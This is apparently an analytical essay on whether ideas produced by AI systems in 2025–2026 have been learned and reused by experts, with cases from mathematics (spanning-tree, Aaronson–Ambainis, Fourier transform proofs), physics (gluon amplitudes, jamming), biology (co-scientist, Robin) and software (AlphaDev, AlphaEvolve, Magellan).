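Time matters most in judging whether an idea is useful to others. The sum-product paper followed the unit distance proof within weeks, but the application to harmonic analysis came in about November, six months after the proof. At that pace, a result from late November 2026 might not reach a distant field until the middle of 2027, so a lack of follow-up papers in early December is no evidence that an idea is unproductive.

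### A minimum spanning tree in linear time

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point of a network, such as the shortest cable layout that joins a group of towns. A linear algorithm has a running time proportional to the number of links, m. No algorithm can do better than linear time in general, because it has to look at every link.

If no two links cost the same, the cheapest link out of any point belongs to the tree, and the most expensive link on any loop does not. Algorithms for the problem rely on these two facts. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan used the second in a randomized algorithm that picks half of the links at random and finds the cheapest way to connect points using only those. It then discards every other link that would be the most expensive on a loop formed with these connections. In a network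 with a million points and 100 million links, at most about two million links survive on average. The algorithm's expected running time is linear.

A deterministic algorithm has to find the useless links without random choices. Bernard Chazelle came very close in 2000, with a running time proportional to m times α, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most about 4 for any network a computer could store. In August 2026 *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed Chazelle's bound as the best known.

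On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, removed the last factor above linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified its argument, then simplified and clarified it.

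The result may also settle the speed of an older algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm and proved that it is as fast as any that works by comparing edge weights, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running time. If the new algorithm also works by comparing edge weights, as the comparison with Chazelle's bound implies, then the 2002 algorithm must run in linear time too. People would have had a linear-time algorithm for 24 years without a proof of its speed, and the AI's contribution would be the argument that a linear number of comparisons is enough.

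The origin of the idea is unusually clear, because the people best placed to claim it credited it to the AI. They also simplified the argument, which is evidence that they understood it. They have not yet had time to use the idea on another problem, and the published version already combines the AI's argument with their own editing. Aaronson calls the question a huge open problem on which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years, but he is judging the problem's difficulty, not the idea's originality.

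### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers can be vastly faster on random inputs, which have no hidden pattern to exploit. They measured speed by the number of times an algorithm reads its input. The probability that a quantum algorithm accepts after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits, so they restated the question as one about polynomials.

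Let p be a polynomial of degree d whose value is between 0 and 1 for every string of bits. The influence of a bit is, roughly, how much p changes on average when that bit flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if p varies by a fixed amount overall, then some bit has influence at least 1/d^c, for some constant c.

An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes the bit's value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the resulting polynomial. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is almost constant, so its value shows whether the quantum algorithm would accept. On most inputs, the number of reads is at most a fixed power of T.

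The difficulty was to get a guarantee that does not depend on n, the number of bits. The Poincaré inequality, a classical result, already implies that some bit has influence of at least about 1/n, but with a trillion bits that is only a trillionth. The new proof guarantees about 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d, so at degree 10 some bit has influence of at least about a millionth, however many bits there are.

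The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof on November 6 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). PSI's research system found it using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof comes with a complete version in Lean, which matters because people have wrongly thought the conjecture settled before. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson celebrated a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, then added that they had retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

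Four theorists who had no part in the discovery then explained the new proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They build their explanation around certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of its bits that determines the function's value regardless of the other bits, and a fractional certificate gives each bit a weight instead of including or excluding it. The first of the four main steps is an inequality that connects these certificates with influence, from which the conjecture follows.

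That inequality depends on another that compares all pairs of inputs, which in turn depends on a lemma about routes between inputs. The argument then reduces to inputs that differ in every bit, where it uses the determinants of two matrices. Blanc and colleagues relate this last step to the "butterfly lemma", which David Reimer had used to prove a well-known inequality in probability, and they relate the comparison of pairs to the Poincaré inequality. The proof thus extends tools that specialists already had, which probably helped them understand it.

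The article by Blanc and colleagues gives up the best exponents to make the ideas clearer, which requires more understanding than copying the proof would. It is dated one day after the announcement, but the theorists may have had more than a day to understand the proof, since Aaronson had known about it for several weeks (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). Blanc and colleagues also used Anthropic's public models while they worked, so the article does not show what they could have done without AI. They do not plan to publish it in a journal or at a conference, so a count of formal publications would miss the best evidence of uptake so far.

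Aaronson had not yet understood the proof and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Specialists had proved many special cases, some that summer, and he thought it "very likely" that people would have found a full proof given some more years.

### Faster than n log n

The Fourier transform turns a list of n numbers, such as samples of a sound, into n numbers that measure how strongly each frequency is present. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the direct method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which dates from the 1960s, splits the list into its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It splits each half the same way, and because the list can be halved log₂ n times, the total is about n log₂ n steps. For a million numbers, that means about 20 million steps instead of a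 trillion.

Fast integer multiplication uses the same method. The computer treats each number's digits as a list, transforms both lists, multiplies them entry by entry and transforms the result back. David Harvey, who with Joris van der Hoeven found the first n log n algorithm for multiplying integers, wrote a note on OpenAI's algorithm in October. He recalled in it that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

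The October algorithms take about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the number of nines is approximate, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. For a million numbers, the saving over n log n would be about three parts in ten trillion. Aaronson expects no direct practical use. The result matters because it shows that n log n is not a lower bound.

Seven weeks later OpenAI published the answer for the Fourier transform. If a computer may only add two numbers at a time after multiplying each by a constant, the transform can be computed in n(log n)^(1/2) operations, up to a factor smaller than any fixed power of log n. For a million numbers, the square root reduces the logarithmic factor from 20 to about 4.5, though the hidden factors could outweigh this. A matching lower bound proves that no algorithm limited to these operations can do substantially better.

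Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the Fourier transform needs at least (n/2) log₂ n such operations if no constant is larger than 1. His proof uses the determinant, which measures how much a transformation stretches volume. The Fourier transform's determinant is n^(n/2). Each operation with constants no larger than 1 can at most double the largest determinant obtainable from the values computed so far, so reaching n^(n/2) takes at least (n/2) log₂ n operations. The new method's saving must therefore come from constants that grow with n. Programmers usually avoid large constants because they can magnify rounding errors.

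OpenAI's own models, not outside experts, produced the main extension of the October result, so it is not evidence that people learned the technique. Aaronson found the lower bound more shocking than the algorithm, and said that old questions were now simply getting answers, "rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues".

Matrix multiplication followed a similar course. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve had each saved a multiplication or two on small matrices. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent for large matrices from about 2.371 to 2.25, using what Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, calls a completely different approach. A follow-up paper extended the method from complex numbers to every number system that mathematicians call a field, and in late November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, admits in its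 post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that such a proof might be possible. He had planned to believe that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for about a month.

### Five more results

| Result | Date in 2026 | Idea or content | Uptake by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve rank records | August to November | AI-assisted searches with Noam Elkies's technique of 2006 raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 | The searches themselves apply a human idea |
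| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | A proof about the distribution of prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean | Aaronson expects that understanding it will probably take years |
| QIP(2) = PSPACE | Late November | A quantum proof system with two messages is as powerful as one with many | Other results quickly drew attention away |
| Lattice cryptography | November 30 | A faster quantum attack on some structured lattices, and three papers that support the security of other systems | Cryptographers assessed the risk, and the US kept its encryption standards |
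| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | December 4 | Spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly disprove it | Too recent to judge |

The rank records that Quanta Magazine described in November, by contrast, came from an AI-assisted search that adopted a person's idea. The searchers reached a higher rank with a method that number theorists had used for 20 years. The new curves are valuable in themselves, but a number theorist who studies them would mostly relearn Elkies's idea.

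The response to the lattice results, which The Record reported in December, was fast because cryptographers had to find out at once whether the attack endangered systems in use. A panel concluded that the attack did not break the main US standards, but expected it to improve. To assess the risk, experts must understand what a result implies, but they don't have to learn to use the method.

Anthropic's models produced the Riemann proof for Levent Alpöge, who also announced the Jacobian counterexample. Reading the Lean file at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct" the ideas for themselves.

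### More understanding or less

Of the people quoted here, Moshkovitz has had the most trouble with an AI proof. She had worked for many years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast algorithms cannot find even good approximate answers to many optimization problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. In messages that Aaronson published, she compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics and said that nobody could read it without AI help. The paper used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out the approach. When she wanted the exact claims for one component, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which assembled them from all over the paper.

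Her complaint is partly about bad writing, which an editor could fix, and partly about the idea. The proof relies on a new code (a way of writing information with built-in redundancy) whose recursive construction she calls "alien craziness". She suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. But she also thinks there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and imagines a future in which AI checks and carries out the ideas of people with vision.

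Of the autumn's results, this code looks most like knowledge unique to machines, since a specialist did not recognize it as a variant of anything she knew. She also found it the hardest to learn. By contrast, the steps of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof resemble known lemmas, and four theorists soon had a readable version. If this pattern holds, ideas closest to what experts already know will tend to spread fastest, and early uptake will understate how original the machines' ideas have been.

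The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replies that anyone may solve open problems, though he also wants to keep human understanding at the center. He expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, but in October almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. By November he was comparing the many new results to the first look at pond water through a microscope, and wondering when, if ever, there would be time to digest them.

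Experts can sometimes recognize the main step of a proof almost at once. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the most important result of the year so far in its field. The theorem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. The determinant is easy to compute, but Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes more than any polynomial number of steps.

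A day later, Aaronson said that, from what little he understood, both proofs first compress something and then use diagonalization, a standard way to build an object that differs from every item on a list. He called diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the program Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni created for this kind of question.

Fortnow and Aaronson draw different conclusions about what AI can originate. The next great question is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow wrote in November that settling it requires new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". He held the same view on December 3, after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle the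 question soon. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". By his own account, Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought a system that could fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off, and he did not imagine that AI models would be finding proofs themselves within five years.

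## Hypotheses from language models in physics and biology

Ideas from language models are adopted more slowly in physics and biology than in mathematics, and their adoption is harder to see. Software can check a formal proof without an experiment, but a proposed drug or biological mechanism has to pass laboratory tests, and a formula in theoretical physics has to be useful to other physicists. In the unit distance proof, a model originated a method that mathematicians outside OpenAI soon used on different problems. None of the best-documented cases from physics and biology in 2025 and 2026 matches this, though a formula for gluon scattering comes closest.

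### An amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find the probability that gluons interact in a given way, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude by adding up diagrams of the possible interactions, starting with tree diagrams, which have no closed loops. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but the total is sometimes very simple. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for the case where two gluons have negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.

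The textbook result is that the tree amplitude is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, which physicists can write relative to any reference direction, and a suitable choice makes all n vectors perpendicular to one another. The amplitude can then be nonzero only if each vector is multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta.

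A gluon's momentum can be written as a product of two vectors, λ and λ̃, each with two components. The argument fails in the half-collinear regime, where the λ vectors of all the gluons lie along one line. There, physicists cannot use the convenient reference direction because it makes some polarization vectors infinite. In ordinary spacetime, aligning the λ vectors also aligns the λ̃ vectors, so the regime is interesting only with complex momenta or in a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

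According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that the amplitude was not always zero. Guevara derived an extremely complicated expression for it that the three could not simplify. They tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but Strominger recalls that it "just fumbled". In January 2026 Strominger's former student Alex Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI, invited him to try the company's newer models on the problem.

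### What the models added

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the amplitude explicitly for up to six gluons. The interesting part depends only on signs s(i, j), which are +1 or −1 depending on which side of gluon i's λ̃ vector gluon j's vector lies. The general expressions are sums of products of these signs and quickly become long as the number of gluons grows.

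| Gluons | Terms in the general expression | Factors in the short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes who did what. The physicists worked out the long expressions by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them for the special case in which one negative-helicity gluon decays into n − 1 positive-helicity ones, noticed a pattern and conjectured a formula for every n:

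A = ½[s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½[s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)] × … × ½[s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2+…+(n−1))],

where 2+3 stands for the sum of the λ̃ vectors of gluons 2 and 3. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the product is too. With four gluons, for example, the amplitude is zero if s(2, 3) and s(1, 2) have opposite signs, whatever the other factor is.

An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. The recursion sums the contributions from every way of dividing the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. In the decay case, every group of two or more contributes zero, which leaves only the division into single gluons. The physicists spent a week working through the solution and checking it by hand. They also confirmed that the formula behaves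 correctly when one gluon's energy approaches zero.

The formula was new to the field, but the model did not come up with the idea of looking in the half-collinear regime. Guevara and his colleagues cite Edward Witten's earlier observation that these amplitudes are concentrated at a point in twistor space, an alternative mathematical description of spacetime. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) likewise treats their result as confirming an earlier conjecture. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) concludes that the model contributed pattern recognition but not the "conceptual leap of knowing where to look". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its conclusion agrees with OpenAI's own account.

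Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading expert on amplitudes, had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years. In a comment that OpenAI published, he called the new expressions strikingly simple, but said he had long felt that computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. Strominger was unsure whether his group would have found the formula, saying they might have thought of a trick the next day or "never gotten it".

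### What other physicists used

Physicists outside the team built on the paper within weeks, mainly on its finding that the amplitude exists. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, extended this finding to a theory with additional particles and symmetries, which theorists use as a testing ground. They proved that one of the theory's hidden symmetries also holds for the new amplitudes. The usual proof does not cover these amplitudes because its method discards contributions that exist only when momenta are specially aligned. Their construction starts from the general amplitude, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro's formula covers only the decay case.

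Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, applied the finding to self-dual theories, which are simplified versions of theories such as gravity. Physicists had thought that nearly all tree amplitudes in these theories were zero, although the corresponding classical equations have a rich set of solutions. The paper shows that every self-dual theory has nonzero tree amplitudes, including theories with particles of higher spin than the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. It calls the finding that the gluon amplitudes are not zero a "powerful observation".

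A reference work, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026), also includes the finding. It repeats the standard statement that the amplitudes vanish, then corrects it in a footnote. Miller is writing another paper with Guevara, so this is not a fully independent acceptance of the finding.

The original team has also reused the proof's strategy successfully. In March, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) followed the same steps for gravitons in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. The general expression for five gravitons has 44 terms, which reduce to a product of three factors in a special region. This is the best sign in the case that a machine's argument contained a reusable idea. But OpenAI's models played "a significant role at all stages", so the paper does not show what the physicists could do with the idea without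 the models' help. Brandhuber and colleagues also did most of their calculations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then confirmed them.

By October, physicists were looking for a deeper explanation. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) argues that the gluon amplitude is topological, meaning that, like a knot invariant, it does not change under certain continuous deformations. Its new formula shows that many of the apparent jumps in the original expression are not real. Such an account would be closer to a concept than the original formula, because it would explain why the answer is simple.

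Particle accelerators cannot test these results. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that the amplitudes are nonzero only for a vanishingly small set of momenta, so they do not themselves contribute to the probabilities that experiments measure. Physicists can check the formula only mathematically, which helps explain why the field accepted it so quickly.

### A proof about jammed spheres

A second case from physics is a proof of something its authors already believed. Hard spheres packed tightly enough become rigid, a process called jamming. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi (who later won a Nobel Prize), Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues described this transition in a simplified model with infinitely many dimensions. Their solution contains three numbers, a, b and c, which determine how common very small gaps and very weak forces between the spheres are.

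The numbers appeared to satisfy a + b = 1, but the physicists had no proof. Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, reports that they had found the relationship about a decade before they could explain it. There was good reason to believe it. Together with a second relation between the numbers, it gives

α = 1/(2 + θ),

where α describes the small gaps and θ the weak forces. Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators had predicted the same formula from a separate argument about when a packing is barely stable.

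In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) present a proof that they found by working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and then verified themselves. The identity was not a new hypothesis, and proving it did not change its predictions for real packings. The proof was new to the field, since two of the people who knew the problem best had not found one. Its method would count as a concept that experts learned from AI only if it helped physicists with another problem.

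### New to the field, or new to the person asking

An earlier case from Lupsasca's work shows how easily a model can seem original. He was stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, which are rapidly spinning, magnetized remnants of stars. A ChatGPT model solved it in 11 minutes, though with a small error in the final answer. It used a mathematical identity that was new to Lupsasca but had been published in a Norwegian journal in the 1950s.

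In the best-known biological case, the AI proposed an idea that the researchers who asked already knew but that had not appeared in a journal. Google's AI co-scientist uses several language-model agents to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how the same cf-PICI can turn up in different bacterial species when related pieces of DNA rarely do. A cf-PICI is a piece of DNA that spreads between bacteria by packing itself into virus-like particles.

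The researchers had already worked out an answer over several years in the laboratory but had not yet published it. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the shell that protects its DNA, and can attach it to tails from different bacterial viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using different tails lets cf-PICIs enter more species. According to *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026), the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched this mechanism. A 2023 paper had already reported part of the answer, that cf-PICIs take only their tails from viruses.

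The system also proposed other explanations. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reproduces one in which the DNA travels partly in outer membrane vesicles, small bubbles that bacteria shed, so it does not always need a virus's tail. The Imperial researchers could recognize the right hypothesis because they already knew the answer. Without that knowledge, a laboratory would have had to test several, although it could have used the system's ranking to decide where to start.

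This design can show that a model is able to reach a conclusion that experts reached by experiment, but not that the experts learned the mechanism from the model or could not have found it alone. The other hypotheses are more relevant to those two points, and some opened new lines of research. They have to be judged by what the experiments find and whether other laboratories use the results.

### A drug candidate and an audit

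*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Ghareeb and Chang asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, in which the center of the retina deteriorates. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, then proposed drugs and experiments. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested the next round.

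The process led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ghareeb and Chang write that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before. This claim concerns one drug, so it is narrower than a claim to have found a new way of treating the disease. The experiments used cultured cells, which can show that a drug makes cells clear more debris but not that it preserves sight. If ripasudil works in patients, the discovery will be valuable, but doctors could prescribe the drug without learning any idea that applies to other cases.

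*When AI Does Science* (2025) audited a later system, Kosmos, by trying to disprove three of its hypotheses in radiation biology. Kosmos had linked cells' capacity to repair DNA to the response of p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer, but the evidence was indistinguishable from noise. It also identified the gene CDO1 as a regulator that researchers would not have guessed, and this finding held up statistically. The audit warns that such systems may often rediscover known patterns "under new guises". Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why biologists cannot adopt an idea just because it sounds plausible and new.

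The gluon formula took a week to check by hand, while a biological hypothesis can take months or years to test. The short time since 2025 may therefore partly explain why biology has no case as strong as the unit distance proof. A biological equivalent of the sum-product paper would come from a laboratory outside the original team. The laboratory would take a mechanism first proposed by a model, use it without the model to predict what would happen in a different organism or disease, and confirm the prediction.

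## AI-found algorithms and heuristics in production software

Software offers the clearest evidence of adoption, because engineers can time a new piece of software within hours and open-source projects publish every change. The evidence of learning is much weaker, because a computer can run a routine that no engineer understands.

### One instruction fewer

Sorting programs divide a long list into shorter and shorter pieces and use special routines for pieces of three, four or five numbers. Computers run these routines so often that small speedups matter. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, June 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that found faster routines. AlphaDev works in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the processor, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers.

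Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev extends AlphaZero's method to a single-player game. It starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the program runs on test inputs, and AlphaDev receives a reward based on whether the output is correct and how short or fast the program is. For sorting three numbers, the tests cover every possible order. The game is hard partly because a single wrong instruction can ruin the whole program.

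The best human-designed programs for short lists used sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that each put two numbers in order. For three numbers A, B and C, the network first orders B and C, so that B ≤ C. Its last two comparisons then produce

min(A, B, C), max(min(A, C), B) and max(A, C),

which are the smallest, middle and largest numbers. But B is never larger than C at this point, so the smallest number must be min(A, B). AlphaDev's program calculates this instead and saves one instruction. If A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, for example, both versions give 2, 5 and 7. Mankowitz and colleagues call the trick the swap move.

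AlphaDev shortened the program for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42. For four numbers it only matched the 28 instructions of the best human program. The researchers proved, with a brute-force search that ran for more than three days, that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers.

### Where the speed came from

The team translated the three routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the C++ standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of open-source programming tools. The project accepted them after review. This was the first change to these routines in over a decade. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the running times before and after the change.

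| Numbers in the list | Old time (nanoseconds) | New time (nanoseconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | 64% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 71% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1% |

These times are probably averages per number, though the article presents them as totals, because no ordinary processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. Mankowitz and colleagues report similar improvements of up to 70% for five numbers and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The saving shrinks because the short routines do only a small part of the work on a long list.

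The swap move can explain little of the 70% speedup. LLVM's new routine for five numbers came from an AlphaDev program with 43 instructions, only about 7% shorter than the best human program. Mankowitz and colleagues also attribute the speedup to the absence of branches, points where a program chooses between two paths. A processor predicts which path the program will take and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Programmers could already avoid branches by using sorting networks, so LLVM could probably have gotten most of the speedup without AlphaDev. LLVM's source code still includes a version of the four-number routine that branches after each comparison.

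Google DeepMind (2023) presented AlphaDev as surpassing algorithms that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. That claim is fair for program length, but the speed gain in LLVM came largely from replacing code that did not use the best known method.

A further result suggests that the swap move was easy to find. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a standard optimization method that makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps the improvements. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on all three routines with less computation. It failed when it started from an empty program, and AlphaDev also beat it on routines for lists of varying length, which need branches.

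Soon after the paper appeared, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported on Twitter that GPT-4, a general chatbot, had proposed deleting the same instruction from the existing code. This is not a fair test of discovery, because someone who already knew the answer chose the code and the question. Still, both results suggest that the hard part was looking for a redundant instruction in code that people considered finished.

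The swap move is still the clearest case in production software of a reusable technique that people learned from a machine. Mankowitz and colleagues worked out why it is valid and note that the same argument applies to similar structures in larger sorting networks. A programmer can learn it from one line of algebra and use it without AlphaDev. But it is a small idea, and their paper does not report anyone using it to shorten a routine that AlphaDev had not already improved.

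### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers

AlphaEvolve, whose language models rewrite programs to raise a score, has improved Google's software as well as mathematical constructions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer must first supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. People therefore still decide what to improve and how to measure it.

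*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes three uses at Google. In the first, AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centers. A computer that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if most of its processors are idle, so choosing a better computer for each job leaves less capacity unused. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

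AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%. The speedup came from a new rule for tiling, or dividing large matrices into blocks that a chip can process efficiently. Engineers had already heavily optimized an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, but AlphaEvolve found redundant logic that they could remove.

In its 2025 account of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind said the scheduling rule's readability was an advantage because engineers can debug readable code and predict how it will behave. But an engineer who can see what a rule does may still not know why it works better than the alternatives.

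The three cases also differ in what an engineer could learn from them. The best tiling depends heavily on the hardware, so a good solution for one chip may be useless for the next. The circuit change resembles the swap move, since engineers already know to remove redundant logic and the machine found a place where they had not. The scheduling rule is the most likely to contain a general idea, but its adoption shows only that it saves capacity. To show that they had learned a concept from it, engineers would have to use that concept to design a good rule for a different scheduling problem without AlphaEvolve.

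### A compiler rule in 143 lines

A compiler translates a program into processor instructions and makes many decisions that affect the result's size and speed. One is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing it with a copy of the function's code. Inlining avoids the overhead of the call and can allow further simplifications, but many copies make the program larger. Finding the best combination of decisions is impractical for large programs, so compilers use heuristics, rules that usually give good results.

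In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for inlining in LLVM's compiler that makes compiled programs smaller. They started from a rule that never inlines. A language model proposed new rules in C++, and the system rebuilt the compiler with each one and measured the size of a large Google program compiled with it. After a day and a half, the best rule made the program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. When the researchers left the numerical settings to a separate tuning program, the search passed 5% in about five hours.

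They then compared the new rule with a neural network that Google already uses for the same decisions, on more than ten other programs.

| Inlining rule | Form | Average reduction in program size |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's own rule | 2,115 lines written by people | Baseline |
| Google's neural network | Learned numerical weights | 8.52% |
| Magellan's rule | 143 lines written by AI | 8.79% |

The neural network that LLVM uses to decide which functions to inline is the clearest example of people using an AI's method without understanding it. Google's engineers rely on its decisions, but its weights do not give them a rule that they could explain to a colleague or apply elsewhere. They can use it safely because LLVM checks that inlining a function is allowed before using the network, so a bad decision can make a program larger or slower but cannot make it give wrong answers.

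Magellan's rule performs about as well, and people can read it. It strongly favors inlining a function that is called from only one place in the program, because the compiler can then delete the original function as well as the call. It also favors functions that only read data, since inlining these often lets the compiler remove other code. Chen and colleagues call the preference for functions with one caller a key insight, but LLVM's own rule already gives such calls a large bonus. Magellan mainly found better weights for familiar factors, much as AlphaZero gave a higher value to a pawn advance that chess players already knew.

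The difference in length also overstates how much simpler the new rule is, because LLVM's rule has to balance size against speed, while Magellan's only had to reduce size. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rule with both goals would be as short.

Magellan had more difficulty improving speed. When the search started from a rule that inlines nothing, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3 Pro found a rule that beat LLVM's. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the Gemini 2.5 Pro search, and it eventually produced one that made the test program 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. The gain is small, but LLVM's engineers had been working on inlining for decades.

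In another experiment, Magellan searched for a rule to decide which values LLVM should consider first for registers, the small number of very fast storage slots in a processor. LLVM's human-written rule is elaborate. The search produced an unexpectedly simple rule that gives every value the same priority, and the compiled program performed only 0.15% worse than with the human rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that the order in which values enter the queue was enough for good performance in this case. Compiler engineers can apply this lesson without AI by trying the simplest priority rule before writing a complicated one, although the experiment covered only one large program.

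Chen and colleagues ran their LLVM experiments on Google's internal version of the compiler. They designed the rules so that the public project could include them, but they do not report that its maintainers accepted any. AlphaDev's routines did go through the maintainers' review, but a reviewer mainly has to check that a routine sorts correctly and runs faster, which takes less understanding than finding the next such improvement.

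### Two factoring records without a new algorithm

AI can also help engineers get much more out of an idea people already have. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can find the two large primes whose product is part of the public key. According to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The largest one publicly factored by 2020 was RSA-250, named for its 250 digits. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896.

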